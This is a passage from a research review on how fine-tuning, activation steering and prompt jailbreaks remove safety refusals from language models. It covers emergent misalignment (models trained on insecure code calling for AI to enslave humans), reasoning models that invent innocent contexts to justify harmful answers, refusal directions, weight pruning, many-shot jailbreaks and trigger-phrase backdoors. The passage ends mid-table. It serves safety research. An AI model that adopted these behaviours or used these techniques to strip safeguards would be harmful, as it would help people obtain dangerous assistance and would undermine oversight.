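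A customer is unlikely to do this by accident, because making a model respond identically to everything is not useful in itself. The study's control condition, which trained the same ten models on all of Alpaca, is more relevant to accidental damage. After that training, the models gave harmful answers to between 36% and 42% of requests.

Li and colleagues repeated the two-stage attack in 2026 on two smaller models. On 50 harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74% to 6%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's fell from 100% to 22%. The researchers suggest that a model with stronger refusals at the start keeps more of them. The evidence for this is thin, because Qwen's rate fell further (78 percentage points against 68) and Llama received twice as many passes through the data in the second stage. In the original study, the larger Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 93% of requests.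 Li and colleagues also detected refusals by matching phrases, which tends to overstate harm.

### Harmless requests that a model would have refused

Models sometimes refuse a harmless request because its wording resembles something dangerous. In *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues described what happens when training overrides such refusals. They reworded harmless Alpaca requests so that a model was more likely to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. Training on these pairs teaches the model to answer requests it would have refused, as harmful fine-tuning does with harmful requests. The researchers hypothesize that this change can carry over from harmless requests to harmful ones.

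The table shows the average harmfulness of three models' answers to AdvBench prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, where 1 is a clear refusal.

| Model | Ordinary Alpaca | Reworded requests | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Two other sets of harmful requests gave the same ordering. A content filter flagged none of the reworded training examples as harmful.

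The study's attack success rate makes the damage look greater than these scores do. It counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 94% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B had none. If the other 6% all scored 1, the successes averaged (2.82 − 0.06)/0.94, or about 2.9 out of 5. With an average that low, many of them cannot have been fully harmful, though some were.

If the explanation is right, training on requests the model refuses more often should make it more harmful. To test this, the team reworded 100 harmless requests in four ways. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. After training on each version with the same answers, its average harmfulness was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Training on the original wording left it at 1.00.

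Training a model on requests it often refuses is not enough by itself to make it answer harmful ones. In a simpler experiment, the researchers inserted alarming words into harmless requests, either all together at the end or scattered through the text. Before training, the model refused the two versions 94% and 91% of the time. After training, its success rate on AdvBench was 5% when the words had been at the end and 69% when they had been scattered. If the alarming words always come at the end, the model can learn to disregard the end of a request and keep its other refusals. If they are scattered, it can't do this and has to become less inclined to refuse in general. Each condition in both experiments had only one training run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

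Wang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training the model on the same reworded requests, this time with refusals as the answers. If their explanation is right, this should not make the model more harmful, and it did not. But one of the resulting models refused every harmless request too, and another refused two thirds of them. A model that refuses everything looks safe whether or not the explanation is right, so the researchers treat the question as unresolved.

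The effect on ordinary customers depends on how many such examples their data contains. In training sets of 1,000, reworded requests had little effect until they made up most of the data. The success rate on AdvBench was 4% for ordinary Alpaca, 15% when half the examples were reworded, 30% when 70% were, and 94% when all were. Most datasets probably fall well below those levels, but those of a security company with thousands of questions about malware, or a poison centre with questions about overdoses, might not. These two cases are inferred from the explanation, since the study used general-purpose data.

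### Training a model to reason

Developers also train models on mathematics and programming so that they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reported that this training can weaken refusals even when the problems are harmless. The retrained models often recognised in their reasoning that a request was harmful. They then assumed an innocent context without being told of one, for instance that the user was a security professional testing a system, and answered. The study found this in several open-weight reasoning models and reported that adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data largely prevented it.

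DeepSeek built some of its smaller reasoning models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, from base models that had never had full refusal training. Those base models already refused few harmful requests, so a high rate of harmful answers from the resulting reasoning models does not necessarily mean that reasoning training removed refusals.

### Emergent misalignment

The datasets so far contained good answers, but emergent misalignment comes from data that is bad in one narrow respect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained insecure code and did not mention the security flaws.

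The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to users who had asked for nothing harmful. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a better guide to how common the behaviour is.

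Two control experiments narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code gave essentially no misaligned answers, so programming data in general was not responsible. Misaligned answers also almost disappeared when the training answers contained the same insecure code but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Insecure code alone therefore does not produce the effect, which also depends on whether the answer works against the person who asked.

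Betley and colleagues also compared the models trained on insecure code with jailbroken models, meaning ones fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken models gave harmful help when a user asked for it, but rarely gave misaligned answers to the open questions. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to harmless questions, yet still refused most of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. A test made up only of harmful requests could largely miss this second kind of failure, so a tester needs harmless open questions as well.

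Researchers disagree about what changes inside such a model. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a model's internal activations before and after training and found patterns that correspond to types of character. The most important pattern was typical of text in the voice of morally bad characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the bad behaviour. On this account, the model had already learned the bad character in pretraining, and training on insecure code made it more active. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

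In *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Giordani argues that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier safety training and exposes bad behaviour that was already there. This could be part of the cause, but it cannot be all of it, because the OpenAI study also produced emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training.

Judges can exaggerate emergent misalignment by mistaking a broken model for a malicious one. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) includes an example in which a retrained model was asked about an image and described an unrelated skydiving scene. The judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95, though an invented scene is a sign of a damaged model and little evidence of malice. Betley and colleagues guarded against this error by excluding incoherent answers from their count.

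### Why some harmless training does great damage and some almost none

Several teams have trained models on ordinary Alpaca examples, and their results range from a large loss of refusals to a slight gain.

| Study | Model | Training data and method | Harmful answers | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | All of Alpaca, all weights | 0.3% → 16% | Worst rating only |
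| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 100 random examples | 0% → 13% | Worst rating only |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 examples, all weights | 6% → 75% | Judged unsafe |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 examples, LoRA | 6% → 2% | Judged unsafe |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 6% → 45% | Judged unsafe |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 18% → 5% | No refusal phrase |

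In direct comparisons, the training method makes the largest difference to the rate of harmful answers. Using the same model, data source and judge, Guo and colleagues measured a rate of 75% for Llama when they trained all the weights and 2% when they used LoRA. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 64% and 4.5%. Training on harmless data can still be unsafe with LoRA, though. With 5,000 examples, Llama's rate rose to 45%, while Qwen's rose to only 9%.

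Li and colleagues also used LoRA and 5,000 Alpaca examples, but their Llama model refused more often after training. They made one pass through the data, while Guo and colleagues made several. The two studies also used different models and ways of counting, so the number of passes may explain only part of the difference in their results.

Heavy training on a small dataset also damages the model's other abilities, which makes the 75% result less alarming. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU fell from 69% to 55% in that experiment. That is a loss of about a fifth, twice the limit that Hossain and colleagues set on the harder MMLU-Pro. After all-weight training on 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. The Qwen2.5-7B result is stronger evidence that ordinary data can remove refusals from a model that otherwise still works. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 7% to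 64% after training on 100 examples, while its MMLU score fell only from 74% to 70%.

The choice of model probably matters as well, but the evidence is less direct. He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 100 random Alpaca examples and found a harmful-answer rate of 13%. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B equally intensively on the same number of examples and found a rate of about 75%. Part of that gap seems to come from the model, because He and colleagues also found a rate of 26% for Llama-3-8B, twice that of Llama 2. The rest could come from changes between Llama 3 and 3.1, from the different harmful requests, or from the judges. He and colleagues counted only answers with the worst rating, and counting every unsafe answer gives a higher rate for the same model.

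The choice of judge can change the reported rate by tens of percentage points. For the 100 examples selected by internal state, He and colleagues reported 71% with their usual judge and 95% when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase. For random examples, the figures were 13% and 19%. But the choice of judge doesn't explain the contrast between all-weight training and LoRA, because the same judge scored both.

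With very small datasets, even the order of the examples can change the result. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful but trained a model to present itself as completely obedient. After this training, up to 72% of Llama 2's answers to harmful requests received the worst rating. Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different set of harmful requests and got 78%. When they shuffled the same ten examples, the rate fell to as little as 8%. Wang and colleagues trained three newer models on this dataset, and the models' average harmfulness scores on AdvBench were between 1.00 and 1.26 out of 5. A single run on ten examples is therefore poor evidence of how much damage such training does.

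## Why a little training is enough

In many of these experiments, training on between one and a hundred examples removed most of a model's refusals, while the model kept most of its other abilities. An explanation has to account for why so few examples are enough and why the model loses its refusals before its other abilities. Researchers have looked for the cause in the first words of an answer, in the model's activations and weights, and in its pretraining. Evidence supports each of these explanations, but none is complete.

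### Refusal training mostly changes the first few words

Most refusals begin with one of a few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that refusal training changes little beyond these opening words, and calls this shallow alignment.

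To test this, they compared the chat model with its base model one token at a time. They took a harmful request *x* and a harmful answer *y* written in advance. At position *k*, both models receive the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token *v*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

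$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one leading to a refusal and the other to a harmful answer. At the first position, the chat model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.30. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.30) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.70), or about 1.14. If the probabilities some tokens later are 0.60 and 0.55, the divergence there is only about 0.005.

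In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the chat model diverged widely from the base model over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less afterwards. So once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat model went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time.

Tests on base models show why such a small change can be enough. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, even though the model had no refusal training. In ordinary text, people who start by declining rarely go on to comply, and the base model had already learned that pattern. Refusal training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such an opening more likely, and the usual methods do little beyond that.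 Written training examples don't include refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a low score would discourage a harmful continuation, but a model that always opens with a refusal never produces one.

Shallow alignment would also explain why refusals disappear so fast. The chat model assigns the lowest probabilities to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, so the loss is largest there. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the gradients and the changes in the model's probabilities were also largest at those positions. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. In a separate comparison, the share after training was 4.6% when changes to the first five tokens were strongly discouraged and 88.9% without this constraint.

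Shallowness can't be the only reason that refusals are easy to remove. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to return to refusing after a harmful opening. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 4.5% of the time, compared with 57% for the original model. Harmful fine-tuning still worked on this version, although the success rate was lower in several cases.

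The training method also affects how shallow the change is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a staged version. The staged version raised the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs show up mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. A model's activations can therefore contain information that its answer is harmful while it continues to generate that answer.

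### Refusal depends heavily on one direction in the activations

As a model processes text, each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Just as a list of two numbers is a point on a plane, a list of several thousand is a point in a space with that many dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared average activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the paper found one direction between the two averages that largely controlled refusal.

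Projection measures how far an activation extends along a direction. For an activation **x** and a direction **r** of length 1, that amount is **r** · **x**, and taking it away leaves

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{r}$$

Suppose that **r** is (0.6, 0.8), a harmful request produces the activation (5, 5) and a harmless one produces (1, −0.5). The amounts along **r** are 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 for the harmful request and 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 for the harmless one. Subtracting 7**r** from the first activation and 0.2**r** from the second leaves (0.8, −0.6) and (0.88, −0.66), which are almost the same. A real model's activations have thousands of other dimensions, which still contain information about what each request is about.

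When the researchers removed the direction while the models were running, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction left most of the models' ordinary abilities intact. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, compared with 79.9% before.

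If refusal depends mainly on one quantity, retraining only has to lower that quantity, and can do so without changing the model's knowledge of chemistry or law. This would help explain how training on a single mild request weakened refusals in all 44 topics of Sorry-Bench. But Arditi and colleagues showed only that refusal needs the direction, and did not measure what fine-tuning does to it. They also acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

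One result suggests that models have other ways to refuse. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests in HarmBench, but to only 4.4% when it also received its default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines.

Russinovich and colleagues studied how retraining affects Gemma 2 9B, using a set of four directions instead of one. Removing the set from the original model cut its refusals from 42 out of 42 harmful requests to 12. They then estimated a new set from the copy they had retrained on one request. Removing the new set from the original model left 26 refusals, so the two sets overlap only in part. The average angle between them was 29 degrees. Retraining seems to have shifted the directions that separate harmful from harmless requests without erasing them. The study did not report the same measurement for a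 model retrained on harmless data, so it is hard to tell whether 29 degrees is a large shift.

Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, lack of ability and unclear requests, and found a distinct direction for each. But steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, and the differences in style between kinds of refusal to other features.

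*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two more complications. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreak prompts stopped a model from refusing, but it still represented the request internally as harmful.

### Safety behaviour rests on a small part of the weights

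In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests and for answering ordinary ones. They then isolated the weights that mattered for refusals but not for other tasks.

The weights that mattered for refusals but not for other tasks made up about 3% of the total. Setting them to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. But removing the weights that mattered most for refusals, including those that other tasks also used, reduced accuracy to about 35%. A similar analysis of low-rank components, the simple matrices that add up to a weight matrix, found that about 2.5% of them were critical for safety.

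If so few weights support refusals and little else, a small change could damage refusals while leaving other abilities intact. Freezing those weights during fine-tuning should then protect the model. The researchers tried this while training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary Alpaca examples, and the table shows the resulting attack success rates.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
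|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped noticeably only when the attack used ten examples. With 100, freezing almost half of the weights, chosen for their importance to safety, did not weaken the attack. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old ones. Fine-tuning can therefore break refusals without changing the 3% of weights, although damage to those weights can also break them.

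These rates count answers that contain no refusal phrases. They are much higher than the 19% that He and colleagues found with a similar count, probably because the training was more intensive. This difference does not affect the comparison between frozen and unfrozen weights. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only one model family, from 2023. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the broader idea that safety occupies a part of the model that linear methods can separate from the rest.

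### How harmless training reaches those weights

The sparse account makes accidental damage harder to explain. If only a few directions in the space of weights affect refusals, training on an unrelated subject should almost always change the weights very little along them. If there are 100 such directions in a model with 8 billion weights, a random update would have, on average, about one 80-millionth of its squared length along them.

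Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training drifts into the sensitive directions even when its first step avoids them. The reason is that the gradient changes as the weights change. Suppose a model has one ordinary weight *a* and one weight *s* that affects refusals, both starting at 0, and the loss on a harmless task is

$$L = -a - as$$

The gradient for *s* is −*a*, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only *a*. Once *a* has grown, training changes *s* too. After a short training time *t*, *a* is about *t* and *s* is about *t*²/2. If the damage to refusals grows with the square of *s*, it grows with *t*⁴, so doubling the length of training multiplies the damage by 16. If training had changed *s* from the start, doubling its length would multiply the damage by only 4.

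The general theorem gives the same fourth-power law under three conditions. A few directions must account for nearly all of the model's sensitivity, the first gradient must have almost no component along them, and the curvature of the loss must bend training towards them. Refusals would then hold at first and fail quickly afterwards, and checking the first gradient would not reveal this risk.

The law applies only early in training, and the proof starts from an idealised model that already refuses perfectly. The experiments tested whether a score for the overlap between a weight change and the sensitive directions matched the harm that followed, using seven datasets and two small models. They did not test the fourth power. With full fine-tuning, openly harmful examples and bad medical or financial advice had higher scores than dialogue summaries or random mathematics problems. The score did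 not identify the damaging Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method selects, and it had no clear relation to harm with LoRA. Springer and colleagues calculate the score from the finished weight change, so it can show that training moved the weights along the sensitive directions, but not that curvature caused this.

Guo and colleagues locate the damage near the model's output. They measured how much small changes to each layer's weights affect the probability of a refusal. After they trained a Llama 3.1 model on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity fell in the middle layers and rose 11-fold in the last layer. For answers to science questions, the last layer's sensitivity rose only 1.2-fold.

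They also decoded the activations of each layer as if it were the last, to see how the model's prediction of the first word developed. In the retrained model, the signal for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance words grew earlier and ended higher. On this account, the model still produces a tendency to refuse, but a stronger tendency to comply overrides it.

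Two further results support this less strongly than they seem to. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the retrained one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words, but this was almost bound to happen because a model computes its next word directly from those activations. The smaller effect of copying from earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests that much of the change happens in the later layers.

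The researchers also forced the retrained model to begin its answers with a refusal phrase. In one version, this cut harmful answers from 60% to 2%, which they took as a sign that the model's internal sense of harm was intact. But Qi and colleagues got a similar drop from base models that had never learned to refuse, so the result could come from ordinary language skills.

After a model was trained on 100 harmless examples, training it on ten refusal examples brought its rate of harmful answers back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 refusal examples were enough. That fits the idea that the model kept most of what it needs to refuse. Training a base model on the same ten examples would show whether the retrained model learns to refuse more easily than the base model does.

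### Models tend to return towards their pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, start from the difference in scale between pretraining and refusal training. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, because predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. A model with limited capacity favours the larger dataset. When new data disturbs it, their theorem says that its fit to each older dataset *i* worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

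$$|\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_i \approx \text{constant}$$

Here |*D*ᵢ| is the size of the dataset and Δ*D*ᵢ is how much further the model's output moves from it. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the refusal data, the same disturbance moves the model 1,000 times further from the refusal data than from the pretraining data. The researchers call this property elasticity, comparing it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

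In one experiment, researchers saved copies of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training towards the earlier stage gave a lower loss than training towards the later one in all 27 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

In another experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster before levelling off, and they ended up less safe. Across three sizes of Qwen, the early drop was steeper in larger models. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. If this holds for much larger models, refusals could become easier to remove as models grow.

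The theorem matches real fine-tuning only loosely, because it describes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas fine-tuning comes last and usually uses only the new data. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as its main limitation.

Other experiments only partly support this theory. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 extra refusal training before training it on 100 harmless examples. Without the extra refusal training, the model ended up giving harmful answers to 75% of requests. With 256 extra refusal examples, the rate was 86%, which fits the theory, but with about 10,000 it was 60%. For Qwen2.5, the corresponding rates were 64%, 72% and 68%.

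Harmful fine-tuning is also only partly a return to pretraining. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 69% of requests, while the chat model did so for 89% after harmful fine-tuning. The retrained models have lost one part of their post-training but kept much of the rest, so they still follow instructions and answer as assistants, which base models do poorly.

### Whether a retrained model still recognises harm

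A model that has stopped refusing might still treat a request as harmful and answer anyway, or it might have come to see the request as less harmful. To find out, Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to rate 100 requests from Sorry-Bench from 0 (harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful), before and after training on one request. For each rating *i*, they took the probability *p*(*i*) that the model gave to that digit and calculated the average:

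$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i \cdot p(i)$$

A model that gives ratings of 8 and 9 a probability of 0.5 each has an expected rating of 8.5 for that request.

After retraining, the model's mean harm rating for the requests fell from 7.97 to 5.96 out of 9. It rated 93% of the requests lower than before and 3% higher. If training had only suppressed refusals, the ratings should have stayed about the same. But a mean of almost 6 is still far from harmless, so the model had not lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Training probably suppressed refusals and also shifted the model's judgment of harm. Russinovich and colleagues favour the explanation that a shared notion of harmfulness changed, because ratings fell across categories.

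The experiment does not settle this, because training that rewards compliance could change what the model writes about harm, including its ratings, without changing how it represents harm internally. The study also reported no ratings for harmless requests. If those had risen too, the model might simply have become less precise and moved all its ratings towards the middle of the scale.

A signal of refusal or harm survived in the studies by Guo and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, but those results are compatible with a change in judgment here. Guo and colleagues trained on harmless data, and Zhao and colleagues studied prompt jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged. A reward for harmful answers may well change a model's judgment more than either. A developer should not rely on a retrained model to screen the requests it receives for harm without testing it again.

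### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these accounts can be true together. A model computes the first word of its answer from its activations, a direction in those activations can determine whether it refuses or complies, and certain weights produce that direction. Curvature could explain how harmless training changes those weights. But the freezing experiment contradicts the strong version of the sparse account, in which a fixed 3% of the weights is responsible for refusals.

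Retraining might only suppress a model's refusals, or it might also change its judgment of which requests are harmful. To find out, researchers could measure the directions for harmfulness and refusal separately in the same model, before and after retraining, on both harmful and harmless requests. If only the refusal signal weakens, the model still recognises harm but no longer acts on it. If harmful requests also move closer to harmless ones along the harmfulness direction, its judgment has changed. Running the test after training on harmless examples and after training on harmful ones would show whether the two kinds of training work differently.

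Researchers could isolate the effect of pretraining by giving two models the same refusal training but different pretraining data, then retraining both on the same harmless examples. If only the shallowness of refusals matters, both models should lose their refusals at about the same rate. If models return towards their pretraining, the loss should depend on the pretraining data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* came close to this test when it found that including safety-related text at the end of pretraining reduced how much later training eroded refusals. This suggests that pretraining plays a role, although the same text may also have made the refusals deeper.

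## Retraining and prompting compared

A language model gives every possible answer *y* to a request *x* a probability that depends on the request and on the weights *θ*. Adding up the probabilities of all the answers that would fulfil a harmful request gives the chance that the model complies:

$$h(x, \theta) = \sum_{y \in H} p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where *H* is the set of those answers. Refusal training makes *h* small. A prompt jailbreak raises it by replacing *x* with a different input *x′* and leaves *θ* alone. Retraining replaces *θ* with new weights *θ′*, after which the model may comply with the request exactly as someone first wrote it. Most of the practical differences follow from this.

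| | Prompt jailbreak | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to send text | The weights, or a hosted fine-tuning service |
| Persistence | Lasts as long as the text stays in the conversation | Lasts in every conversation with that copy |
| Cost per request | Extra text and often extra attempts | Almost nothing after one training job |
| Breadth across topics | Depends on the prompt and the request | Usually wide, even after narrow training |
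| Damage to utility | Only in the jailbroken answers | Possible in every answer |
| What a provider can observe | Prompts and answers on its own service | On its own service, also the training data and the finished model |
| Repair after release | Possible for a hosted model, not for downloaded copies | Provider can withdraw a hosted model, not a downloaded one |

### Access, cost and damage

Anyone who holds a model's weights can both retrain it and prompt it, but most users of a hosted model can only prompt it. A provider's ability to see and repair problems depends more on who runs the model than on the kind of attack. A provider that hosts fine-tuning can examine the training data and the finished model, which give it more evidence than a prompt does. A company that has published its weights doesn't see either kind of attack on copies that other people run.

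A jailbreak prompt can still work after ordinary retraining. *One Leak Away* (2025) built jailbreak prompts for the public chat version of Llama 2 and tested them on copies fine-tuned on Alpaca. They worked 69% or 73% of the time, depending on the format of the training examples. A developer who adapts a public model may therefore inherit its known jailbreaks.

Suppose retraining costs *F* once and a jailbreak adds a cost *c* to each request. Retraining becomes cheaper after *F*/*c* requests. Murphy and colleagues paid an average of $50 per job, so if a long jailbreak adds one cent of text to each request, retraining becomes cheaper after 5,000 requests. With a short jailbreak, it could take hundreds of thousands. If the jailbreak works only one time in ten, the user needs ten attempts on average, so retraining becomes cheaper sooner. Price alone is rarely a good reason to retrain a model,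 and reliability is probably a better one.

Retraining a model to give harmful answers in one category tends to make it give them in others too. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for harmful answers in a single category at a time. The retrained models averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for harmfulness across all the categories tested, and scored only slightly higher in the category they were trained on. Training on privacy violations was the main exception.

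In 2025, retraining looked like the only way to get both compliance and competence, because Nikolić and colleagues had found that jailbreaks made models less accurate. More recent results show that this loss can be small. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering.

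The loss also depends on the type of task. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly needed recall. In a preliminary test that required the model to act over many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. These are estimates for a skilled attacker, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak.

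How much ability a model loses through retraining also depends on the method. Kabir and Tiganj compared three ways of changing the weights, all of which raised harmfulness close to the maximum. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Llama originally scored 51.8%. It scored 32.5% after training on harmful examples, 48.6% after training with a reward and 52.2% after a direct edit that removed its refusal direction. Qwen originally scored 45.5%, then 37.6%, 47.4% and 45.2% after the same three changes. A jailbroken frontier model can therefore lose a smaller share of its ability than a small model retrained on harmful examples. But a jailbreak prompt affects only the answers given in response to it, whereas the Llama model trained on harmful examples also became worse at harmless questions.

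### Hard cases

Many-shot jailbreaking is a prompt jailbreak, but it is among the attacks that seem to fall between prompting and retraining. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes it as filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. With enough examples, the model continues the pattern on a new question, which researchers call in-context learning. The same examples could be used as a dataset for harmful fine-tuning. In a prompt, however, they don't change the model's weights, so the user has to send them again in every new conversation.

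Learned input vectors are harder to classify as retraining or prompting. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and researchers can search for lists that match no token. Using such a list doesn't change the weights, but nobody can type one into a chat window. It counts as tampering here because it replaces the activations at the model's input.

These vectors can do more than text but less than new weights. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a small model trained to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias. No learned prefix could adapt it optimally to tosses from only two kinds of coin, while changing the weights allowed more flexibility. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that for a given single layer of a transformer, the design behind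 current language models, there are datasets that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce. They also proved that there is a transformer strong enough that a suitable prompt can make it approximate any function in a broad class. The limit therefore depends on the model, and neither proof shows where it lies for a model that people use.

Steering edits a model's activations directly and leaves the request and the weights unchanged. It adds a third input to the formula, which only someone who runs the model can supply. Steering also counts as tampering, and it differs little from editing the weights, because an engineer can edit the weights once to remove a refusal direction and get much the same behaviour from then on.

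Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that almost surely no prompt can put a model into the same internal state as steering. A model with a limited context accepts a finite number of prompts, so they can produce only finitely many points in a continuous space of activations. To match a prompt's result, steering would have to move an activation exactly onto one of those points, which has probability zero when the initial weights are random. The proof extends to trained models and to steering directions computed from the model itself.

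The researchers tested this on three models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer. A search through the vocabulary recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they gave a small Llama model many-shot prompts, adding examples made it comply more often but moved its activations further from the steered ones. This counts against *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which describes prompting and steering as ways of changing a model's beliefs in a single Bayesian framework. The two accounts may still be compatible, since the Bayesian one describes behaviour and the other describes exact internal states.

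The theorem rules out only an identical internal state. A prompt may still reach a nearby state, or a quite different one that leads to the same harmful answer. In the same paper, a simple attack on the opening of the answer raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 4% to 93%, and steering raised it to 99%. For a version hardened by training with disturbed activations, the rates were 0% under the first attack and 91% under steering. The paper identified harmful answers by matching phrases, which probably overstates the harm, but it used the same method for both attacks.

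The last case is a model retrained to comply only when a request contains a certain trigger phrase. Both the weights and the request differ from the original, so classifying this case requires changing them one at a time.

| Attack | Original model, altered request | Retrained model, plain request | Retrained model, altered request |
|---|---|---|---|
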